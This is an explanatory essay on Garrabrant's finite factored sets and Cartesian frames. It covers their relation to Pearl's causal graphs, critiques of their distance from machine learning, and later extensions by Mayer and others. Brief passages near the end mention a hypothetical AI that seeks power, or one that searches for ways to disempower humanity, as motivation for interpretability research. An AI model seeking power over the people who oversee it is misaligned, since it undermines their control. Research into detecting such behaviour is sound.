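The last step is intuitive, and *Qualitative Mechanism Independence* (2025), which also models variables with independent noise, proves it. The first step is the reason the definition of history needs its second condition, the one about combining answers from two elements. Without that condition, evidence could create a dependence between factors inside the history and factors outside it, and the proof would fail.

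Completeness, the other direction, is harder to prove. It requires showing that if the histories of X and Y overlap, X and Y are dependent in at least one allowed distribution. The probabilities in the independence equation are polynomials in the probabilities of the factors' answers, so if the equation holds for every allowed distribution, it is an equation between polynomials. A polynomial breaks into irreducible pieces in only one way, much as a whole number breaks into primes. Garrabrant's 2021 proof used this to show that if X and Y are independent in every allowed distribution, their histories share no factor.

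The classical theorem about d-separation is a special case of the new one. Two nodes of a graph are d-separated exactly when they are independent in every distribution the graph permits. Converting the graph into factors gives the same distributions, so d-separation and structural independence must be equivalent for nodes. The new theorem also covers all variables that are not nodes, such as the mean of several nodes or whether two of them match.

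### How much older methods could already do

Specialists in causal graphs have had a way to handle exact functions since 1990, when Dan Geiger, Thomas Verma and Pearl published a rule called D-separation, with a capital D. *Distinguishability of causal structures under latent confounding and selection* (2025) explains that it adds one step to the usual rule, which is to add everything the known variables determine to the known variables before checking the routes. In the graph X → Y → Z, with Y marked as an exact function of X, knowing X means knowing Y as well. This blocks the route from Y to Z, so D-separation gives the right answer for the mean and its noisy copy. The example counts against ordinary d-separation, but it does not show that graphs cannot handle exact functions.

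Structural independence goes further in some cases. One example has two coins, a variable for whether they match, and a noisy report on the second coin. The first coin and whether the coins match together determine the second coin, so the second coin is independent of the report given those two facts. Given them, the second coin's history is empty, so structural independence gives the right answer.

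We can draw a graph with arrows from both coins to the match, marked as an exact function, and an arrow from the second coin to the report. D-separation doesn't reveal the independence, because the graph shows only that the match is some function of the coins. For a different function, such as one that ignored the second coin, the independence wouldn't hold. We could redraw the arrows so that the second coin is the exact function, but then we would lose the corresponding fact about a noisy report on the match.

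A factored space works better than a graph when people know the functions relating the variables. Graphs are more convenient when people know which variables depend on which but not how, as is common in science. Garrabrant told Filan on AXRP, Filan's podcast, that parts of Pearl's theory allow exact functions, but that inferring causes from data works much worse there. D-separation doesn't answer that complaint, because it is a rule for reading independences off a graph you already have.

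Factored sets have their own disadvantage in inference. Garrabrant acknowledged in his talk that Pearl's method can sometimes infer an order that his own can't. He correctly attributed this to Pearl's extra assumptions about how the world divides into variables, but those assumptions are often reasonable. A researcher comparing smoking with lung cancer, for example, has good reason to think these are sensible variables.

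### Forcing a variable to take a value

The largest gap concerns interventions. Pearl distinguishes seeing that X has some value from making it have that value, which he writes as do(X = x). In a graph, "do" removes all the arrows into X and sets its value, leaving everything else alone.

*A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives a small example. A hidden cause U equals 1 with probability p, and X and Y are exact copies of U. If you observe that X = 1, then U and Y must also be 1. If you force X to be 1, U and Y are unaffected, so the probability that Y = 1 is still p. In the same way, a falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause one.

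Factored space models have no "do" operator, and this example shows why it is hard to add one. If U is the only factor, then U, X and Y all divide the space in the same way. Under Garrabrant's variable non-realism they are therefore one variable, so we can't change X while leaving Y alone. Treating them as one variable helped when the question was whether an arrow should start from X or from its copy, but it is a disadvantage once somebody can move the needle by hand.

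We can repair this when the factors come from a graph. Suppose the probability of rain is 30%, and the pavement is wet 90% of the time when it rains and 10% of the time when it doesn't. Seeing a wet pavement raises the probability of rain to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%. To represent someone hosing the pavement down, we set both W₁ and W₀ to "wet" and leave R alone, so the probability of rain stays at 30%. This works because we know which factors belong to the pavement.

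A factored space doesn't generally specify how to intervene on a variable, because a variable can be any function of the factors. Suppose we want to set the mean of the two coins to ½. We could set the coins to (0, 1) or (1, 0), and variables that depend on the first coin could take different values in each case. The instruction "set the mean to ½" is therefore ambiguous until we choose one of these settings.

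The field of causal abstraction already studies this problem. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) describes the field's aim as determining when a high-level model can safely stand in for a low-level one as a causal model. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* describes the usual requirement as interventional consistency. Roughly, you should get the same result whether you intervene on the detailed model and then summarise, or summarise first and then make the matching intervention on the simple model. Factored space models can describe variables at both levels within one space, but they have no such requirement because they don't define interventions.

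During Garrabrant's talk, Ramana Kumar asked whether Pearl also needs data from interventions to infer causes. Garrabrant replied that the theory in chapter two of *Causality* doesn't use them. Andrew Critch added that for some causal graphs the joint distribution alone is enough to recover the whole graph with probability 1. Both were right about inference, but people usually want a causal graph so that they can predict what will happen if they act. A doctor who has inferred that one variable comes before another still needs a "do" operator to ask what a drug would change.

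### What specialists have made of it

Specialists in causality seem to have published few assessments of factored sets, so the evidence is mostly indirect. Mayer listed *Factored space models* as submitted to the *Journal of Causal Inference*, which shows that its authors wanted specialists to judge it.

Other researchers have shared some of this dissatisfaction. *Causality and Semantic Separation* (2026) argues that d-separation is a rule about diagrams and conditional independence a property of distributions, and that neither explains how the mechanisms behind the data produce independence. It also questions why we need probability to explain causality, since purely deterministic systems have causes too. Garrabrant's definitions of history and orthogonality address this concern, since they use only functions and bring in probability afterwards. But *Causality and Semantic Separation* keeps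 the graph and gives d-separation a deterministic meaning. *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, published in August 2026, also starts from d-separation and D-separation.

Specialists can share Garrabrant's complaint without adopting his replacement for the graph. The strongest argument for switching would be a problem they already care about that structural independence can solve and graphs cannot. The example of the mean and its noisy copy is not such a problem, because d-separation can handle it. The matching coins example is a real gain, but it requires knowing an exact function that most applied researchers would have to guess.

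## The view that the work is elegant but disconnected from machine learning

Researchers who study trained neural networks look like natural users of a theory that can question the choice of variables. The complaint against both frameworks is that they have given such people nothing to work with. It runs as follows:

1. Today's AI systems are neural networks that get their abilities from training.
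2. Work that makes AI safer has to tell us something about those systems.
3. Neither Cartesian frames nor finite factored sets lead to a claim about a trained network that anyone could test.
4. So the two frameworks have done little for safety.

Nobody disputes the point about neural networks. No critic seems to have published the whole argument against Cartesian frames and finite factored sets by name. The clearest support for the claim that they lead to nothing testable comes from people who liked the work.

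### What a Cartesian frame implies about a network

Soon after the 2020 series appeared, Rohin Shah, who worked at the AI company DeepMind, summarised it in his personal *Alignment Newsletter*. He told readers to treat Cartesian frames as a way of thinking about agency, and not to expect them to show how to find agents inside a neural net.

He still liked the series. He thought it was the best formalisation so far of where to draw the line around an agent, a question people in AI safety had long discussed. It also gave him one new idea, that an agent can observe something only if the environment has complete control over it. One of his checks on foundational theory is whether he can explain the key results without esoteric notation. Cartesian frames did very well on this check because he could reconstruct many of the theorems despite skipping most of the proofs, though he left out the general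 definition of a subagent as too unintuitive. A theory that passes is easier to apply, though someone still has to find an application.

Shah pointed out that a Cartesian frame takes choice as basic, so it doesn't apply directly to deterministic physical laws. The same problem arises with a trained network. Once its weights are fixed, it computes one function of its input, so its frame has only one row, and the network controls nothing and trivially observes everything.

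Shah got round this by imagining that the network "chooses" its parameters, so the rows are all the functions that a network of that architecture could compute. He suggested that such a network observes its inputs, because it can make its outputs depend on them in any way. But he warned that, under the definition, a single missing conditional policy makes a property unobservable.

Real networks don't meet the Cartesian Frames definition of observing an input. For example, suppose an artificial neuron reads two bits and fires if their weighted sum passes a threshold. Its options include copying the second bit and reversing it. To observe the first bit, it would also need an option that copies the second bit when the first is 0 and reverses it when the first is 1. That function is "exclusive or", which a single threshold neuron can't compute. So by this definition the neuron doesn't observe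 its first input, even though it could copy that input to its output.

A larger network can compute "exclusive or", but it has the same problem with larger inputs. Consider a network that reads a black-and-white image of 100 pixels and answers yes or no. If it observed every pixel, its options would include every possible rule for sorting the images, because any such rule can be built by combining "always yes" and "always no" pixel by pixel. There are 2^(2^100) such rules, and 2^100 is about 10^30. A network with a billion 32-bit parameters has at most 2^(32 billion) settings, so it must fail to observe at least one pixel.

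So Cartesian frames do imply something about neural networks. But this result follows from counting, and it doesn't help an engineer understand how a particular network uses its pixels. Garrabrant hoped to find partial and approximate versions of his concepts, and a version of observation that came in degrees would be more useful here.

### Learned features as the motivation for factored sets

In September 2021, Shah gave factored sets a motivation from machine learning. On one view, deep learning matters because a network learns which features are relevant from a suitable dataset, so nobody has to write them by hand. Factored sets suit that view better than Pearl's graphs because they don't take the variables as given.

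His example was a menu of six items: chai, caesar salad, lasagna, lava cake, sprite and strawberry sorbet. We can factor it by type (drink, savoury, dessert) and temperature, or by first letter and number of words. Shah remarked that someone who wanted to know which items need a glass might prefer type and temperature. The task a neural network is trained on favors some factorizations in the same way, but a factored set has no task, so the preference has to come from patterns of independence in the data.

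Shah also raised the difficulty that in a factored-set model the values of all the factors together determine the state of the world, whereas in machine learning the world usually determines the features. He replied that the factors are supposed to capture all the information in the setting, while a real network has limited computation and keeps only an important part of that information.

That reply means we generally can't treat a network's learned features as the factors, because features leave information out and are often correlated, while factors have to be independent. Features can still appear as derived questions, since "does this neuron fire?" divides up the possible inputs like any other question. But then someone has to infer the hidden factors behind them.

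Shah could show only a much smaller inference. Suppose we have data on three bits, each of which is always the "exclusive or" of the other two, and we want to know which one is derived. If A is 0 with probability 0.8, B is independently 0 with probability 0.7, and C is 0 when A and B match, then C is 0 with probability 0.62.

| Pair | Probability that both are 0 | Product of the separate probabilities |
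|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| A and C | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| B and C | 0.56 | 0.43 |

Only A and B are independent, so the theory puts both of them before C. It infers this from observation alone, but this is still far from learning features, because someone has already chosen the bits.

Near the end of the newsletter, Shah returned to his opening motivation, learned features and embedded agency, and said that "we actually haven't done that yet", apart from a few examples like this one. He presented this as future work. In January 2023, when someone asked about finding concepts inside a language model, Matthias Mayer replied in *Using Finite Factored Sets for Causal Representation Learning* that he would probably start on efficient inference after finishing a more basic result.

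### Wache's correction

Readers can easily mistake the motivation for finite factored sets for a result. In 2022 Magdalena Wache wrote an illustrated explanation called *Finite Factored Sets in Pictures*. A newsletter then summarised the theory as a more capable way to represent causality, which might help people build AI systems whose inner workings are easier to interpret.

Wache asked the newsletter for a change because she wouldn't say that finite factored sets are about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. She saw their main attraction as a different language for talking about causality, and therefore about embedded agents and decision theory. The newsletter adopted her wording, and its writer explained that the mention of interpretability was meant to give the theory some context.

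Her correction fits what Garrabrant had told Filan the year before. He had some hope that the theory would change how people think about learning structure from data, but mostly he wanted a basic tool for his own use. He also didn't plan to work much with probability in future, since he had extracted the part of independence he could use without it. Those plans moved the work further from neural networks, because researchers can collect largely statistics from a network.

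If the work's supporters never promised a tool for interpretability, they weren't dishonest in failing to deliver one. But a critic who thinks safety work must deal with trained networks then has one more reason to prefer other research.

### Isolation from the academic field

Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher, made a related complaint in a post about the blind spots of AI safety researchers. The post criticized interpretability research in the AI safety community, though it is sometimes cited against finite factored sets. Casper had often heard people in that community advise junior colleagues not to spend much time on the literature, and he thought the community was renaming and repeating older work as a result. For example, its researchers wrote about "polysemanticity" and "superposition", where a neuron responds to several unrelated features or a feature is spread over many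 neurons, while other machine learning researchers had been studying much the same problem under the name "entanglement".

David Reber, a doctoral student working on causality, made the charge against factored sets in a comment. He thought much of the alignment community's knowledge of causality had stopped at Pearl's textbook. Factored sets seemed to him to be "reinventing causal representation learning", the field that tries to learn causal variables from raw data such as pixels. Casper had written that some academic work seemed to be outpacing the interpretability community on its own goals, and Reber applied the same phrase to factored sets.

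Reber had been drawn to factored sets because they don't take the variables as given. He had asked whether the theory could be used to find concepts in a language model, or to learn about objects and physics from a video.

Another commenter replied that Garrabrant knows Pearl's work and openly builds on it, and that factored sets therefore extend Pearl's approach and aren't a separate one. The commenter added that the survey Reber recommended, by Schölkopf and others, discusses the problem of finding the right variables but doesn't seem to solve it. The commenter agreed that alignment researchers are insular and often reinvent existing ideas.

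The reply is right about Pearl, as Garrabrant's talk and paper show. But Reber's complaint was about the research since Pearl's textbook, so knowing the textbook well doesn't answer it. When someone asked for the page on which academic work had subsumed factored sets, Reber said he wasn't claiming that. He thought the two approaches were distinct but addressed the same question, and that someone who doesn't know the work of hundreds of others on it is unlikely to have a new insight. That is a reason to expect duplication, but he didn't point to a duplicated theorem.

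Reber's comparison does show what a closer connection to machine learning looks like. Some of his labmates had found directions in the internal representations of text-to-image models, such as Stable Diffusion, that can be used to edit a concept in the picture. They also worked out conditions under which this should be possible, and reported cases where the edits failed when the conditions didn't hold. Their theory can therefore turn out to be wrong about a particular model. Interpretability researchers have also begun to use Pearl's distinction between seeing and doing to check their claims, because reading a concept off a network's activations doesn't prove that changing those activations would control its behaviour.

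Reber's criticism is the opposite of the disconnection argument. He believed that factored sets and machine learning had the same goal, and that machine learning was approaching it faster. Wache thought the theory was about something else. If she is right, machine learning's faster progress matters less, but it is harder to say what the theory offers to someone who has to make a trained network safe.

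### The wider quarrel in 2025

More recent criticism applies to all of agent foundations, the research area that includes both frameworks. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, described the awkward conversations that follow when people ask researchers in the field what experiments they plan to do. Some of those asking imply that a field without experiments is probably detached from reality and therefore not useful.

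These general criticisms don't always fit Garrabrant. Critics sometimes say the field mainly reasons about idealised superintelligent systems. One researcher who denied this listed Garrabrant among those who mostly don't, which seems correct, since his main examples are umbrellas, coins and strings of bits. The complaint about a lack of experiments does fit, because neither framework came with any.

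Altair answered that the phenomenon the field studies is substrate-independent, meaning it doesn't depend on what an agent is made of, so researchers can do the work without directly handling "reality". He admitted that they aren't sure which substrate-independent thing they are studying and are still looking for the right mathematical objects. He thinks this makes the research harder, but that the research is necessary for a good future.

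### Whether the argument goes through

The most questionable premise of this criticism is that safety work has to tell us something about today's systems. Garrabrant wrote that *Finite Factored Sets* was aimed at "advanced AI", and his defenders can say that he was preparing for systems nobody had built yet. One commenter made a similar point about embedded agency in general. Practitioners had dismissed the subject because a clean boundary between a model and the world is good enough for predicting the next word, but the commenter thought it would not be good enough for an AI that understands its own situation and seeks power.

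This is a fair reply to anyone who wanted results about the networks of 2021. But if the dangerous systems turn out to be larger, more capable trained networks, the frameworks will eventually have to yield results about trained networks, and the reply only postpones the objection.

The disconnect from machine learning is also hard to reconcile with Altair's defence. If agency is the same phenomenon whatever it is made of, a trained network that makes plans and acts on them is already an example, so a theory of agency should hold for that network and someone should be able to check whether it does. A defender can say the theory isn't finished enough to check, as Altair more or less does. But then we don't yet know that Cartesian frames or factored sets are the right objects, and checking them against real systems is one of the obvious ways to find out.

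A better reply is that work that isn't about neural networks can still help researchers who study them by giving them better questions to ask. *We are confused about agency* argues that agent foundations should focus on the confusions that matter for AI safety, and suggests that a theory of communication and concepts might help with interpretability. By that standard, Garrabrant's work on why blue is a better concept than grue looks more promising than his definitions of subagents.

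The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than critics of the work want. Statements by Shah, Wache and Garrabrant support the claim that the frameworks had no direct application to trained networks when they wrote. To conclude that the frameworks have contributed little to safety, a critic also has to rule out indirect help. The closest example of such help is Shah, who worked at a machine learning company and said that Cartesian frames had given him a new idea about what it means to observe something, though he didn't say that it had changed anything he did with a neural network.

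## Who built on the work

Most work on factored sets since 2021 has either extended the mathematics or explained it to others. People can do both without a neural network to try factored sets on.

In July 2026, LessWrong's list of posts tagged *Finite Factored Sets* had 29 entries: fifteen from 2021, four from 2022, six from 2023, and two each from 2024 and 2025. Garrabrant wrote or co-wrote ten of them, the last in November 2022. Matthias Mayer wrote five of the eleven that followed. The list leaves out work that appeared elsewhere, and it includes a few posts that seem to be mainly about something else, such as a compilation on boundaries and AI safety. Still, it gives a fair picture of the subject, which was most active in 2021 and later came to depend largely on Mayer.

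### Two extensions in 2021

Garrabrant proved his theorem for finite sets, but blood pressure, income and the time of day can take a continuous range of values. Rounding them doesn't fully solve the problem, because two symptoms that are independent given a patient's exact blood pressure will usually be slightly dependent given the rounded figure. Patients with the same rounded figure still differ in exact blood pressure, and both symptoms vary with it.

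In September 2021, two weeks before Garrabrant announced his paper, the LessWrong user Diffractor published *Countably Factored Spaces*, which allows continuous quantities and infinitely many factors. It keeps almost all of Garrabrant's definitions but restricts the questions that one may ask. It also requires the elements to form a compact space with a notion of distance, roughly one that finitely many small patches can cover, however small the patches are. A question is allowed only if any two of its answers lie in regions that don't overlap, where each region contains every answer either entirely or not at all.

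For example, two infinite strings of bits are close if they agree on a long opening stretch. A yes-or-no question passes the test only if every string gets the same answer as all the strings close enough to it. "Is it all zeros?" fails, because a string with a million 0s and then a 1 is very close to the all-zeros string but gets a different answer. "Does it contain finitely many 1s?" fails in the same way. Garrabrant had used these two kinds of question to show that infinite sets cause trouble.

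Under this restriction, the only yes-or-no questions left are those that a finite number of bits can settle. Questions with infinitely many answers, such as "which number between 0 and 1 has this string as its binary expansion?", can still depend on every bit.

The restriction also guarantees that histories exist, which fails for the question about finitely many 1s. For an allowed question, Diffractor's argument runs as follows:

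1. Suppose each set in a shrinking sequence of sets of bits settles the question.
2. Start from a string s and, for each set in the sequence, replace the bits outside that set with bits from some other string t. The answer doesn't change.
3. The resulting strings approach a limit, which keeps only those bits of s that belong to every set.
4. An allowed answer contains the limit of any sequence of its own strings, so the limit has the same answer as s.
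5. The bits that all the sets share therefore settle the question by themselves.

Diffractor also proved that a space of this kind can have at most countably many factors, meaning that one can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. That is still enough to give every rational number its own factor. A commenter under the post, then titled *Countable Factored Spaces*, liked this because it allows something like continuous time, with another moment between any two.

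Diffractor could prove only half of the fundamental theorem, that orthogonal questions are independent. The other half states that questions which are independent in every allowed distribution are orthogonal. Garrabrant's proof of that half relies on the probabilities being polynomials, which they no longer are once they involve infinite products. Diffractor thought the missing half was fairly plausible and invited others to try to prove it.

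Filan had meanwhile independently worked out a different extension, which keeps the whole theorem for countable sets with finitely many factors and doesn't need compactness. The user TurnTrout supplied several essential pieces of the proof. By the end of 2021, the two extensions together gave only half the theorem for continuous quantities, which Filan's doesn't cover.

### Conditioning on an event of probability zero

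Mayer filled that gap. He explained in a comment that he wanted the infinite case because the world is probably infinite in some respects. He hoped for a guarantee that enough data would bring a researcher close to the underlying model even if it was infinite, much as the strong law of large numbers guarantees that the average of independent measurements converges to the true mean. In early 2023 he expected to publish in about a month, under the name "Logical Time Theory".

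The difficulty he faced comes from probability theory. If a dial stops at a random point between 0 and 1, the probability that it stops at exactly 0.3 is zero, so conditioning on that event with the usual formula, P(A and B) / P(B), gives 0/0. Probability theorists avoid this by assigning conditional probabilities for all positions of the dial at once and requiring them to average out correctly over every range of positions. This determines them at almost every position, but the value at any single position could be changed without affecting anything else.

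Garrabrant defines conditional orthogonality by comparing histories given each answer to Z. When Z is continuous, each answer has probability zero, so a statement about a single answer can't be checked against any distribution.

Mayer's solution makes the history a function of the outcome. Suppose we spin the dial and toss two coins, A and B. X shows coin A if the dial stops below ½ and coin B otherwise, and Y shows the other coin.

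| Position of the dial | History of X given the dial | History of Y given the dial |
|---|---|---|
| below ½ | {A} | {B} |
| ½ or above | {B} | {A} |

The two histories never overlap, and X and Y are independent once we know where the dial stopped. If we had to choose one set of factors for each variable that worked at every position, we would need {A, B} for both X and Y, so we would miss the independence.

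In Mayer's definition, a rule picks out a set of factors at each outcome, and its choice may depend only on the answer to Z. The rule has to meet two conditions:

- The answer to Z and the values of the chosen factors together settle X.
- Given Z, the chosen factors are independent of all the others.

The history of X given Z is the smallest such rule, ignoring differences that have probability zero. Two questions are orthogonal given Z if the probability that their histories overlap is zero. Neither definition depends on what happens when the dial stops at exactly 0.3, because that has probability zero.

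In November 2023, Mayer posted a proof of the fundamental theorem for every space with finitely many factors, whatever values those factors take. His main idea was that the history records which factors affect a conditional probability, and when. In the example, changing coin A's bias changes the probabilities for X only when the dial is below ½. This idea replaces the argument from polynomials, which needs finite sums, and doesn't require the well-behaved spaces that probability theorists usually assume when they condition on continuous quantities.

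### What the counterexample rules out

Copying the finite definition would have been simpler. In a finite factored set, the second condition on a history, which concerns combining answers from two elements, requires a set to have the shape mathematicians call a rectangle. In the finite case, factors that start out independent stay independent inside a rectangle.

In October 2023, Mayer gave a counterexample in which the rule about rectangles fails for infinite sets. We can see how it might fail with a case made up for the purpose. Let U₁ and U₂ be independent random numbers, each spread evenly between 0 and 4. For every pair of numbers s and t between 0 and 1, define

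s′ = 2 + s + t/2 and t′ = 2 + t + s/2.

We group the four points (s, t), (s′, t), (s, t′) and (s′, t′) together. For example, s = 0.2 and t = 0.4 give the group (0.2, 0.4), (2.4, 0.4), (0.2, 2.5) and (2.4, 2.5). Any point of the square not in a group of four forms a group by itself. Let Z be the group that contains the outcome.

Every group is a rectangle, because combining the first coordinate of one member with the second coordinate of another gives a member of the same group. Under the finite rule, the history of U₁ given Z would therefore be {U₁}, and the history of U₂ given Z would be {U₂}. These histories don't overlap, so U₁ and U₂ should be independent given Z.

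They aren't. Each group has probability zero, so we have to compare the small regions around its corners. As (s, t) moves over a tiny square, the first three corners sweep out regions of the same area, but the fourth sweeps out a squashed shape with only three quarters of that area.

| Corner | Relative area | Probability given the group |
|---|---|---|
| (s, t) | 1 | 4/15 |
| (s′, t) | 1 | 4/15 |
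| (s, t′) | 1 | 4/15 |
| (s′, t′) | 3/4 | 3/15 |

Given the group, U₁ and U₂ each have probability 7/15 of taking their larger value. If they were independent, the probability that both do would be 49/225, or about 0.218, but it is 0.2.

This can't happen in a finite set, where the probability of each corner is the product of two numbers, one for each coordinate. In a continuous space, that probability also depends on how tightly the neighbouring groups are packed around the corner. Mayer's definition therefore requires the chosen factors to be independent of the rest given Z, instead of setting a condition on the shape of the evidence.

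Mayer found that it is enough to check this for one allowed distribution rather than all of them. The made-up case shows why. Independence requires the product of the first and fourth probabilities to equal the product of the second and third. Here the ratio of those two products is ¾. Changing the distribution of U₁ or U₂ leaves this ratio the same, as long as every range of values keeps some probability, because the changes cancel out.

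Mayer's counterexample also implies that an infinite space may have no smallest history unless someone first chooses which sets of values count as negligible. Three days later, he showed that a history exists once that choice is made for each of finitely many factors.

### Infinitely many factors

With infinitely many factors, no such choice works for all the distributions. Suppose each factor is a coin. If all the coins are fair, the proportion of heads approaches one half with probability 1 as the number of coins grows. If every coin lands heads 60% of the time, the proportion approaches 60% with probability 1, so the probability that it approaches one half is zero. This doesn't happen with finitely many coins, because the same outcomes are possible under any two distributions that give each side of each coin some chance.

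In his November 2023 post, Mayer suggested allowing infinitely many factors but only questions with finite histories. He compared this to an infinite causal graph with a starting point from which one can reach every node. He pointed out that this approach still doesn't allow continuous time, which Garrabrant had listed among his goals in 2021.

| Extension | Values of each factor | Number of factors | Fundamental theorem |
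|---|---|---|---|
| Garrabrant, 2021 | finitely many | finite | both halves |
| Filan, 2021 | countably many | finite | both halves |
| Diffractor, 2021 | can be continuous | can be countably infinite | one half |
| Mayer, 2023 | any | finite | both halves |

Mayer's proof confirms Garrabrant's conjecture about infinite sets with finitely many factors.

In December 2024, Mayer set out the theory in a 29-page paper, *A Theory of Structural Independence*, which he filed under probability and revised in 2025. In it, the history is a "random index set", a set of factors that itself depends on chance. The paper came out almost two years later than he had expected, and its title no longer mentions time. Mayer also wrote a bachelor's thesis at Kaiserslautern and a master's thesis at Bonn during this work.

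This is solid progress on a question Garrabrant left open, but very few people discussed it. Mayer's five posts on LessWrong drew five comments in total. The November 2023 proof drew two. One welcomed the "slow but steady progress". The other advised him to explain why people should care, and suggested opening with a previously unsolved concrete problem that the new theorem solves, or with an important problem that finite factored sets can't handle.

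That was good advice, but it is hard to follow. The best candidate in Mayer's comments is a set of measurements that lie almost exactly on the diagonal of a graph, from which one might want to infer a variable that is exactly the identity. This example shows why someone would need uncountable variables, but it isn't a problem a scientist is waiting to solve.

Mayer wrote in another comment that we want to understand what a neural network will do before running it. He wanted a way to find "search processes" inside a model, so that one could tell if it was searching for ways to disempower humanity. He thought looking only at outputs wasn't enough, because two programs can sort a list in different ways and produce the same result. His theorems establish which variables must be independent when the factors are known, but they don't yet help anyone find a search process.

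### Explaining it to other people

A few people tried to make factored sets easier to learn. Filan published two worked examples of conditional orthogonality in July 2021, soon after his interview with Garrabrant. Thomas Kehrenberg explored the framework with toy examples in March 2022. That December, Wache (2022) published *Finite Factored Sets in Pictures*, the introduction that most readers seem to have preferred. In early 2024, J Bostock wrote two posts translating factored sets into Bayes nets, which are causal graphs read as statements about probability.

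| Post | LessWrong score | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Filan, first example | 56 | 4 |
| Filan, second example | 47 | 0 |
| Kehrenberg, toy examples | 58 | 1 |
| Wache, illustrated introduction | 189 | 35 |
| Bostock, translation to Bayes nets | 38 | 7 |
| Bostock, second part | 6 | 0 |

Wache's post has the highest score of the 29 on LessWrong's list, ahead of Garrabrant's own talk at 157. The order is the same among the posts under *Finite Factored Sets* on the smaller Alignment Forum, but the gap is much narrower, 56 to 54. The scores suggest that people wanted a clear explanation and were grateful for one, but they are weak evidence because a vote takes one click and doesn't show whether the reader ever used the idea.

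Wache wrote the post after a workshop on distillation, or explaining other people's research, led by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. She used coloured shapes and gave readers exercises. For example, if a set has blue squares, circles and stars but its only orange shapes are squares, colour and shape can't be its factors, because there is no orange star. The user kave, who curated the post for LessWrong's readers, said the pictures had led them to think of a factored set as a box with one dimension for each factor. In that picture, a property's history consists of the dimensions along which the property doesn't extend all the way. But kave found the pictures less helpful towards the end, and came away with weaker intuitions about causal inference, which people would need to apply the theory to data.

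Some readers checked the argument in the comments. Wache wanted to show that a causal graph could lead to the same conclusion as a factored set in her example with two observed bits. She assumed that the two bits would determine any further variable. A reader objected that smoke from a kitchen window and screams from the house don't determine whether the house is on fire. Wache agreed and rewrote the passage. Mayer had also pointed out that Wache's reason in that passage for rejecting one of the possible graphs couldn't be right if she accepted another.

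Wache went on to do research on the framework herself. Two years after the post, she was one of three equal first authors on *Factored space models*, and Leon Lang, whom she had thanked for feedback on the post, was a co-author. Nobody has shown that the post led to the collaboration, but the framework has so few contributors that each new one helps a lot.

Bostock's project addressed a real obstacle, because many readers already think in graphs. A simple way to turn a factored set into a graph is to draw an arrow from each factor to every variable whose history contains it. The graph correctly shows which variables are independent when nothing else is known, but it can miss independences that appear once something is known. In the *Factored space models* example of two coins, their mean, and a noisy reading of the mean, both coins point to the full list of results and to the noisy reading.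 Knowing the mean doesn't block those paths, so the graph fails to show that the list and the reading are independent given the mean. A good translation has to keep track of the functions as well as the histories.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in a 2023 review of Garrabrant's talk that he kept going back to causal diagrams, and he suspected that his dislike of combinatorics was to blame. Garrabrant had introduced the talk as a combinatorics talk, and Habryka wished somebody would present the theory differently.

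If presentation were the only problem, Wache's pictures and the 2024 paper's random variables should have helped. Habryka's habits don't prove much on their own, but he was a sympathetic reader who had put in the time, and he knew of explanations that suited him better, such as Christiano's comment. People like him need a benefit from switching that outweighs the convenience of a tool they already know, and for most everyday questions about causes it probably doesn't.

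### Preprints and a journal

*Factored space models* came mostly from insiders. Four of its six authors gave MIRI as an affiliation. The other two were Lang, at the University of Amsterdam, and Holger Dell, at Goethe University Frankfurt and the IT University of Copenhagen. Garrabrant and colleagues posted the paper on a preprint server on 3 December 2024, two days after Mayer's, and revised it on 20 December.

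Mayer had listed the paper by Garrabrant and colleagues as submitted to the *Journal of Causal Inference*. In April 2026, Dell's university in Copenhagen still listed it as a preprint, with December 2024 as its publication date. There is no public sign that the journal has accepted or rejected it. Sixteen months as a preprint isn't unusual for a long mathematical paper, and university pages are often out of date, so we can infer little about the paper's quality from this listing.

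Publication would matter because a referee at that journal would be a specialist in causality with no stake in agent foundations, and would probably ask what structural independence can do that D-separation, the 1990 rule for exact functions, can't. A published answer would reach the people best placed to use the theory. Until then, they have to find a preprint themselves.

### Use by people outside the circle

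Clear cases of people outside Garrabrant's and Mayer's circle using the theory of factored sets are hard to find. Using it would mean, for example, computing a history or relying on the fundamental theorem in a proof about something else. Counting papers that only cite factored sets as related work, or that develop similar ideas independently, would overstate outside interest.

*Qualitative Mechanism Independence* is the nearest candidate. Richardson and colleagues presented it in 2024 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. They start from a hypergraph, a diagram in which one arrow can join several variables to several others, and treat each arrow as a mechanism with its own independent noise. They ask which probability distributions such mechanisms could produce. For an ordinary causal graph, these are the distributions that satisfy the graph's usual conditional independences.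 Their method also covers causal loops and variables that are exact functions of others.

The resemblance to factored sets is quite close. For example, suppose two arrows point to X and neither starts from any variable. Then X must be a function of one noise variable, U₁, and also of another, U₂, which is independent of U₁, so X must be a constant. In a factored set, the same result follows from the definition of history, because {U₁} and {U₂} each determine X, so the smallest set that determines it must be empty.

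But sharing an idea with Garrabrant's work is not the same as using it. Richardson and colleagues work with probabilistic dependency graphs and ask whether a given distribution fits a given set of mechanisms, whereas Garrabrant asks what order of questions follows from the independences. Their paper is better evidence that researchers outside AI alignment are interested in independent noise and exact functions than that they need factored sets. The same applies to the 2026 papers on causality that start from d-separation and express some of Garrabrant's dissatisfaction with it.

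People who wanted to use factored sets asked about it on LessWrong. In November 2021, someone asked whether the theory explains anything about how to update everyday beliefs. In March 2022, Chris van Merwijk asked what plays the part of Pearl's "do" operator. In January 2023, Reber asked about causal variables in machine learning. The three posts scored 5, 8 and 2, and received six comments in total.

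Those are the questions a potential user would ask. The community gave Wache 189 points for explaining the theory but paid much less attention to people asking how to apply it. Some of that difference is normal for a forum, where short questions rarely score as well as long essays. But van Merwijk's question mattered a great deal, and *Factored space models*, which appeared more than two years later, did not answer it.

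### Cartesian frames

There has been much less follow-up work on the mathematics of Cartesian frames than on that of factored sets. The main example is the 2021 paper, in which Herrmann and Lopez-Wild rewrote Garrabrant's forum series for philosophers. Writers on agency have used ideas from frames in their forum posts, but nobody seems to have spent years extending the theory as Mayer did with factored sets.

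One reason is that Garrabrant stopped working on Cartesian frames. By September 2021, his list of things to build from factored sets included a successor to them, which gave others little reason to work on the original. He had also grown unhappy with the basic rule in Cartesian frames for combining options into worlds.

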